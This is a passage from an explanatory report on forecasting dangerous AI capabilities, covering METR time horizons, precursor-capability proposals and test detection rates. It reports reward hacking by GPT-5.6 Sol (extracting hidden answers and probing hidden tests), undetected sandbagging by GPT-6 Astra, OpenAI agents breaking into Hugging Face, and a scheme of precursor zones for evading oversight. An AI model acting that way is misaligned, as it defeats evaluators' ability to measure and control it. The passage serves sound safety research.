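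Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 8 to 16. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long. This roughly fits Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80 per cent horizon was 4 hours according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and whose 50 per cent horizon METR put at 16 hours or more.

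A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model works by itself. The chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

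The human times are also open to question. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts, because the people it hires lack the background of someone already working on the project. The times are least reliable for the longest tasks, because by January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that are 8 hours or longer.

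### Why the doubling time depends on the period

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and recalculated the trend. The last column of the table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at the newer rate.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
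| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Progress probably did speed up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the new figures, suggests that the cause was reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly.

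The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's new task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because it changed the scores of existing models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but says they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty than the old ones.

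The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the faster trends may be partly due to where on the scale they begin.

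### Three forecasts for the next model

By the end of January 2026, a forecaster had everything needed to predict the horizon of Anthropic's next model. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later, on 5 February. With a doubling time of *D* days, the prediction for Opus 4.6 is

320 × 2^(73 ÷ *D*) minutes.

The table gives the result for each doubling time and repeats the calculation for two later models.

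| Model | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 9.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 6.9 hours | Just under 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) | 15 hours | 11 hours | 9 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 48 hours | 24 hours | 15 hours | About a work week |

All three forecasts for Opus 4.6 were too low. The starting value of 320 minutes was probably too high, because it dates from before March, when METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the results of recent models by up to about 20 per cent. Starting 20 per cent lower reduces the fastest forecast from 9.4 hours to 7.5.

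However, the error in the measurements is larger than the error in the forecasts. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the forecast of 9.4 hours becomes a range of 5 to 21 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes all three predictions. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." We therefore can't tell from the Opus 4.6 result which doubling time was right, or whether progress had sped up again.

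Over nine months, the three rates diverge enough to affect planning. The fastest rate came closest to Astra's result if a work week is 40 hours, though that result is approximate and comes from a newer set of tasks. A developer that expected danger at 40 hours would have forecast reaching that point in June 2027 with the 196-day doubling time, or in August 2026, a few weeks before Astra's release, with the 89-day doubling time. The developer would have had about nine months less to prepare than it expected if it had used the longer history, even though that looks like the more cautious statistical practice.

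### Other forecasts that were too low

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a personal forecast from early 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon. The forecaster's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, already raised to account for a faster recent trend, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks, and Astra's horizon of a work week is close to the 40-hour figure.

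The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with hacking tasks. It first estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to every 4.7 months, and by May 2026 newer models had exceeded that trend too. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, so a safety buffer that covered a year of progress at the first rate would last only about seven months at the second.

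The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, asked its panel about METR's 80 per cent horizon. In 2026 it concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts were all too low, but their errors aren't independent, because most forecasters started from the same few measurements and gave weight to the slower years before 2024. Always choosing the fastest recent rate to correct for this would eventually produce forecasts that are too high, though for a developer that is usually a less serious mistake than forecasting too low.

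The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives some support to the faster rates. Naam reports that each five-point gain on the index has corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of the index, and Epoch's estimate for leading models is 14, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, both rates imply roughly three doublings a year, or one every four months.

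### When the tasks ran out

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, because otherwise it can't tell where the curve falls. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

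Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR ran out of hard enough tasks only at the 50 per cent level. There are still plenty of tasks on which Mythos Preview's success rate is below 80 or 95 per cent, and he argues that a 50 per cent success rate is no evidence of reliability. This is a good reason to put an alert threshold on the 80 per cent horizon, which METR could still measure. His argument is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can keep trying after a failure.

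#### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The measurement failed in a different way in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

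The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That probably understates what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it didn't do, although finding a way into hidden files is a relevant skill if the danger is hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

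METR still had to judge whether Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It concluded that Sol hadn't, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR can't use a trend to detect a model that departs from it. When the test stopped working, METR partly replaced the measurement with the forecast that was supposed to predict it. Doing this is least safe when progress is speeding up.

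METR had a more reliable estimate seven months earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and found the model in line with the trend. Its tasks could measure horizons even at the top of that range, so METR could use the result as part of its case that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or copying itself out of human control.

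### METR's tasks of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). It is also the source of the result for Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra could finish tasks of about a work week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time is about 110 days, somewhat longer than the 89 days METR gave in January, but the tasks have changed too much for the difference to show a slowdown.

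The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't check this kind of work automatically, which makes it harder to train models to do it and harder for evaluators to measure time horizons on it.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement; below it, the AI is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR put the human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up at about $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and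 Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The measure can register small gains and isn't limited by the length of the longest available task, though one contest is a narrow sample of AI research.

### Why a horizon is not a danger threshold

Even if METR could measure time horizons perfectly, a developer would still have to know which horizon is dangerous. The buffer calculation for Google's alert thresholds used 40 hours as the dangerous horizon, but only for illustration.

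The UK institute's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, gives a rough idea of how well a general software horizon carries over to a particular harm. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours and *β* was 1, its chance of completing the 20-hour attack should have been

1 ÷ (1 + 20 ÷ 12) ≈ 38 per cent.

It failed all ten attempts, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time at that rate. If its horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, ten failures would happen about 11 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, a horizon of 16 hours predicts a 44 per cent success rate, and its two versions succeeded in three and six attempts out of ten. The horizon fitted Mythos Preview's hacking results but probably overstated the other model's.

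#### Shorter horizons on real work

OpenAI's figures from its own research staff show a much larger gap. In October 2026, its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the Russian report. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, they completed 35 per cent, up from 13 per cent. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. But the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter.

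Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent values lie well outside the data. After allowing for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, and at 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. If they chose harder tasks, the figures would understate progress. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models.

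Naam concludes that the forecasts of very rapid progress are wrong. His comparison is strong evidence against equating a 40-hour horizon with a week of a researcher's ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about when a model becomes dangerous, because some harmful tasks, such as exploiting a known software flaw, are as well defined and easy to check as METR's tasks.

#### A threshold in another unit

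A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research when it speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. That definition doesn't imply any particular time horizon, so METR had to look for the speedup directly. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing the company's researchers.

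METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Simply attributing 80 per cent of the increase to AI implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is just short of the threshold, but the range extends well above and below it. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report and thought the models probably had.

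Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

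#### What would connect the two

To use time horizons as a warning, researchers would have to measure both the horizon and the effect for several successive models. For AI research, they could repeat METR's assessment every few months and compare each speed-up with the horizon of the models in use at the time. For hacking, they could record how far each model gets on realistic networks, using tasks timed on people who know the work. They could then estimate the horizon at which the harm reaches the threshold and set the alert at the lower end of the estimate's uncertainty range. So far there is one such assessment of research speed and a handful of results on simulated networks. Biology is further behind because the largest laboratory trial tested a single, changing mix of models and METR's tasks include no laboratory work.

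Even a good connection between METR's time horizon and a dangerous ability would need regular checks, because a new training method could improve one more than the other. The connection would also fail if the dangerous ability appeared abruptly instead of growing with the horizon.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer also has to predict what its current model will do once it receives millions of requests. A harmful answer that appears once in a million requests will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

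For each test query, researchers estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. They can sample many answers or, for a specific answer, calculate its probability directly from the model. Most of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Among the highest-scoring queries, the points lie close to a straight line. Extending that line gives an estimate of the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

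Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7, 1.8 and then 1.2. The worst of a million queries would therefore produce the harmful answer about 6.5 per cent of the time, although testers who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably not have seen it.

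Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the original sample. The behaviours they tested included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. For dangerous chemistry, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is coarse, since a forecast of 6.5 per cent could mean a risk anywhere from 0.65 to 65 per cent, but it is far more informative than a test that found no harmful answers.

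The forecast applies only to the same model and to queries like those in the sample. Attackers who work together on a new jailbreak don't send typical queries, so a developer would have to include deliberate attacks in the sample and repeat the forecast as attackers find better ones.

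## The proposal to track precursor capabilities and the case against it

A time horizon gives warning of a danger only if the dangerous ability grows along with general ability. Evaluators can instead look for precursor capabilities, the simpler skills a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has proposed a system for tracking them. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody can count on these skills to appear first.

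### Skills a model can't do without

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define a precursor as a "but for" skill, one without which a certain action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to be able to open locks, which takes a steady hand and knowledge of how locks work. Before that, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees to describe how an accident could unfold.

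If a skill is indispensable to a dangerous ability, a model that lacks the skill can't have the ability, so a test for the skill can rule the ability out. To be useful as a warning, the skill must also appear reasonably far ahead of the danger, and it is hard to find skills that meet both conditions. Holding a tool is necessary for picking a lock, but nearly everyone can do it, so it doesn't help a bank work out who might rob it. Skill with locks narrows the field much more, but a thief without it could bribe a guard for the combination. A more advanced precursor gives evaluators a better idea of how close the danger is, but it is also more likely that a model could manage without it.

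Developers had already named some precursors. Anthropic, for example, treated gathering resources, exploiting software flaws and self-replicating as simpler tasks on the way to dangerous autonomy. Pistillo and Stix want developers to agree on a much fuller list for each danger and to work out which skills depend on which.

### The zones leading to scheming

They illustrate this with scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge of it. They arrange its precursors in zones leading up to a red line, where the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The table gives a shortened version, with numbers added for convenience.

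| Zone | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about itself, about how others can affect it, and about oversight that might apply to it |
| 2 | Reason about exactly how others oversee it, about how its goals differ from theirs, and about pursuing its goals covertly |
| 3 | Reason that discovery would make it less likely to achieve its goals, and that it needs to evade or disempower its overseers |
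| 4 | Achieve goals covertly, lie about its abilities, and fake good behaviour in tests |
| 5 | Do the same under strong oversight |
| 6 | Game evaluations without anyone noticing |

Suppose a developer finds during training that a model can work out exactly how its overseers monitor it, which puts the model in zone 2. The developer would tell its national AI safety institute immediately, before release, and the institute might handle the report as ordinary commercially sensitive information. If later tests showed that the model could lie about its abilities, the developer would report that immediately too, but the institute might now classify the information and discuss it only with company staff who had security clearance. The institute would also alert institutes in other countries that could keep the information safe.

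The duty to report is therefore the same in every zone, while the protection given to the information increases from zone to zone. Pistillo and Stix worry that a leaked result could show hostile groups what is possible, or push competitors to cut corners. Their system would still give governments much earlier notice than they had in 2024, when OpenAI, for example, published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model.

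The order of the zones is less certain than it looks in the table. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly in a test, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing, an ability that belongs in zone 4 or 5. But a model following such an instruction doesn't need to reason that discovery would threaten its goals, as in zone 3, because a person has already given it a reason to underperform. The zones may still describe the order in which a model would learn to scheme by itself, but evaluators who prompt for each skill separately could find the skills in a different order. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, so a failure is least reassuring in zones 4 to 6, which cover the ability to mislead testers.

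#### Precursors as triggers

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, went further and proposed that companies replace their capability thresholds with a standard list of precursors. Each company would commit in advance to particular safeguards for each precursor. He thinks outsiders could check these precursors more easily than phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI's first framework used for biological weapons.

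Pistillo also sets out the case against his proposal. People don't understand AI capabilities well enough to write a complete list of precursors, experts may never agree on one, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. If abilities doubled every four months, as some estimates suggest for time horizons, they would double nine times in that time, growing about 500-fold. Pistillo replies that companies could start with the precursors they already agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, and leave the formal standard for later. That would avoid the delay, but the precursors everyone agrees on are likely to be the basic ones, which give the least information about how close the danger is.

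### Cheap tests for developers behind the frontier

A company whose models are well behind the best ones can use a simpler method. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that such a company could adapt, relies on cheap tests as long as three conditions hold. The model must score below the leading models of early 2024 on general benchmarks. It must also score below a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. And the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

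The template leaves the pre-hazard scores blank but gives reference scores to help a company choose them. On LAB-Bench's section on laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79 per cent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 per cent and GPT-4o 57.4 per cent. A company might use these scores to set its threshold at 45 per cent. A model that scored 50 per cent would trigger much fuller testing, even though it scored well below the experts and GPT-4o.

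The company would run the full tests on that model and on any later model trained with at least four times as much effective compute. It would also run them at least once every six months. Before training its leading model further, it would need an outside organisation to approve a safety case arguing that the next increase would not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards.

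This method depends much less on a theory of which skills come first, because other companies have already built and tested stronger models. If a model that scored higher all round wasn't dangerous, a weaker model of the same kind probably isn't either. The comparison fails if the weaker model has unusual strengths, which is why METR adds the condition about biological data. It could also mislead a company that plans to publish its model's weights, if the stronger model was safe partly because its developer kept control of it. Companies at the frontier can't use this method because they have no stronger model to compare with.

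*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six "tripwire" capabilities that would require a developer to have costly safeguards in place, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a biological weapon. It pairs them with the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, so that evaluators can design more practical tests of the skills a model would need to pass them.

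### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

A developer that tests for precursors and finds none will usually keep training until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this is safe only if precursors exist, evaluators can measure them, and they appear far enough ahead of the dangerous capabilities.

They describe two ways in which the warning could fail. In the first, the precursor appears first, but the dangerous ability follows sooner than the developer expected, before the next test. Testing more often would help with this. In the second, the two abilities arrive together because something else causes both. For instance, a new training method that made models much better at carrying out long plans might improve single steps of an attack and the whole attack at the same time. More frequent testing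 wouldn't help then, because a model would never have the precursor without the dangerous ability.

The gap can also close without further training. Better tools or prompts could improve both the precursor and the dangerous ability in a model that the developer has already tested. A model that narrowly fails the test for each component skill may look safe but might pick up what it lacks from information in its prompt.

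A precursor may also turn out to be unnecessary. Evaluators choose precursors by thinking about how a person would do the task, and a model may find another way. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they say developers can't justify such assumptions rigorously, and that there may be too few generations of models before a dangerous one to build a record of successful forecasts.

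They therefore want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, so that outside experts can review them. If the justification isn't good enough, development should stop. Like the strong version of the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer.

#### Why a failed test sets no upper bound

The same objection applies to tests of the precursors themselves, since a model may have a skill that evaluators fail to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. In the CyberSecEval 2 hacking tests, the model exploited only 5 per cent of these flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when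 allowed several.

A developer could try to allow for weak elicitation by raising the score. But if it had doubled the original score, it would have expected a true rate of only 10 per cent. With better tools, the model's success rate in one attempt was 14 times the original score, and nothing in the first result indicated so large a difference. This is a dramatic case, and Barnett and Thiergart note that other benchmarks have shown steadier gains for the same model. Evaluators now routinely give models tools, but they still can't know how much next year's tools will add.

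### The dispute over abrupt gains

Part of the objection depends on whether abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

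In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Addition is a good example. Suppose the answer has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 60 to 90 per cent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from

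0.6⁵ ≈ 8 per cent to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent.

Improvement that looks sudden when researchers score only whole answers looks steady when they count correct digits. AISI's practice of counting the completed steps of a simulated attack likewise makes gradual progress visible.

This explains many of the jumps but doesn't remove the practical problem. Often the whole answer matters, and an attacker gains little from 90 per cent of a working exploit. Evaluators also need to find the smooth measure before the jump, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed jumps that others had already reported. Some jumps also remain when researchers change the measure. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and still found abrupt gains on two standard benchmarks.

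Later reviews have not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. It describes how training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, some with the ability and some without it. The average over many runs then rises gradually with scale, but a developer that trains one very expensive model gets a single run and cannot rely on that average to predict whether the model will have the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested and gives Schaeffer's argument as the main reason for doubt. Both works mostly review earlier research, and neither examines whether dangerous abilities in particular arrive without warning.

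### Predicting a later gain from weaker models

Snell and colleagues also developed a way to predict an abrupt gain by fine-tuning existing models on examples of one task. A model that does no better than chance when prompted may do better after fine-tuning, so the gain appears in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appears in even weaker models.

They measured the strength of a model by its loss, *L*, which shows how badly it predicts text and falls as models improve. A model's score on a task is then roughly

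score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which models begin to do better than that, and *A* is how fast they improve afterwards. Fine-tuning raises *E*, so a weaker model with a higher loss can already beat chance. If *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, *E* follows the curve

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

The researchers fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples and use the results to estimate *k*, *α* and *C*. They then extend the curve back to the few examples a user might put in a prompt. The value of *E* at that point is their prediction of how strong a model has to be to do the task without fine-tuning.

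They tested this on four benchmarks. They made predictions from models with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions were accurate. To see how early they could have made these predictions, they removed the strongest of the small models and tried again. They could predict the gain on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

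These leads are short compared with developers' testing schedules. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google's called for them after every sixfold increase. If we ignore the difference between effective compute and ordinary computing power, a developer on Anthropic's schedule could have counted on a warning before the gain only for MMLU, and a developer on Google's schedule could not have counted on one for any of the four. To get a warning in every case, a developer would have to test slightly more often than every doubling of its computing power, and more often still to have time to build safeguards.

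An ability is much easier to predict once models have begun to succeed at it. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had forecast such abilities across a thousandfold increase in computing power. This is a good reason to design dangerous-capability tests on which today's models already score a little above zero.

They also tried the method on a harder benchmark of programming problems, of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent. They predicted that the gain would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but couldn't check this because no Llama 2 model of that size existed.

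The method shows that an abrupt gain can be predictable, contrary to what Wei and colleagues concluded. But the researchers tested it on tasks where they already knew the gain would come, and on models that differed only in size and amount of training data, so it may not carry over to models with a different design. They warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. An attack on a computer network requires combining skills in this way.

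### Training a model for the dangerous task

Fine-tuning can also show what a current model could do if someone trained it for harm. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, proposes that developers do this routinely. One example it gives is training and testing a special version of a model for the ability to design new biological weapons. When the essay appeared, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and its published reports didn't make clear whether it was running them. One reader, who helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, replied that he had thought even then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning.

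Such a test can reduce the error that the GPT-4 Turbo example revealed. A model that still fails after serious training on the task is much less likely to have the ability than one that fails after a few prompts. The test also gives evaluators an advantage over attackers who can reach the model only through the company's service, because the company can limit or refuse their attempts to train it.

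Barnett and Thiergart accept this for known kinds of attack but argue that it fails for new ones, because people can't write training examples of something they haven't thought of. For instance, developers can collect examples of known software flaws, but not of a class of flaw that only the model could find. The specially trained version is also more dangerous than the one the company sells, so the developer has to keep it isolated and protect its weights at least as well as those of a model already past the threshold.

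### What survives of the objection

In hacking and biology, precursor capabilities have so far appeared before the dangerous ones. Models solved single hacking challenges before they could complete a whole attack on a simulated network. They also outscored most experts on written virology questions before anyone had clearly shown that they helped novices in a laboratory. So there is little evidence yet that precursors and dangerous capabilities appear together, but two fields are too few to show that precursors always come first.

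The warning that the gap may be too small has much better support. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google's biological alert, Google couldn't rule out that the model had already reached the critical level. On AISI's range, models went from completing half of an attack to completing all of it in about two months. Even with weekly testing, safeguards that take seven months to build would not have been ready in time.

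The objection is stronger when the danger is that a model will cause harm by its own actions than when it is that criminals will misuse the model. To prevent misuse, a developer can test a model thoroughly before release and hold it back if the result is bad, even if no precursor gave any warning, though this delays the release. A model that can cause harm by its own actions may do so during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, so a test at the end may come too late.

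Barnett and Thiergart are also right that a model's failure on a test does not set an upper bound on its capabilities. For misuse, however, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers can. A company has a reasonable chance of doing that while it keeps the weights secure and can still change its safeguards. Its chance is much lower once it publishes the weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model themselves and use any tools invented later.

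The case for stopping development whenever a developer can't justify its assumptions is weaker, because the developer could instead finish its safeguards before the first precursor appears, rather than starting them when it does. The safeguards would then be ready even if the precursor and the dangerous capability appeared together. This approach would still fail if a model became dangerous without ever showing the precursor, or if the safeguards didn't work. It also requires a company to pay for protection based on a forecast, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards.

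## A mathematical model of how tests miss a threshold

A developer that relies on tests for warning needs to know how likely the tests are to miss a dangerous model and how late any warning will come. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate both for a simplified world in which danger is a single number. There, tests can track danger closely for a long time and then miss a model that is far over the threshold.

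### The chance of a miss

Bova and colleagues place every AI model on a scale of danger, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A test for level 3 might require finding a simple software flaw, and a test for level 8 might require breaking into a well-defended network. Tests for levels above the model's own never detect anything. A test for a level the model has reached can still miss that level, for example because of poor elicitation. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

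Tests may be more sensitive at some levels than at others, so the function *r*(*y*) gives their sensitivity at level *y*. On a short stretch of the scale that the model has reached, the chance that the tests detect something is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the width of the stretch. If the sensitivity is 0.5 and the stretch is 0.1 wide, the chance is about 5 per cent.

Evaluators miss a crossing if every test between the capability threshold *T* and the model's true level *Y* detects nothing. Suppose the threshold is 5, the model is at 10 and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. There are 50 stretches of width 0.1 between the two levels, and each has a 95 per cent chance of producing no detection. The chance that all of them do is

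0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7 per cent.

With narrower and narrower stretches, the answer approaches *e*^(−2.5), or 8.2 per cent. The 2.5 is the sensitivity multiplied by the five levels between the threshold and the model. If the sensitivity varies, the area under its curve takes the place of this product:

chance of a miss = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *T* to *Y*.

Bova and colleagues derive the formula from a differential equation. Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that the estimate is no higher than *y*, and *f*(*y*) the rate at which *F* rises. For the estimate to be *y*, a test at *y* has to succeed and all the harder tests have to fail, so

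*f*(*y*) = *r*(*y*) × *F*(*y*).

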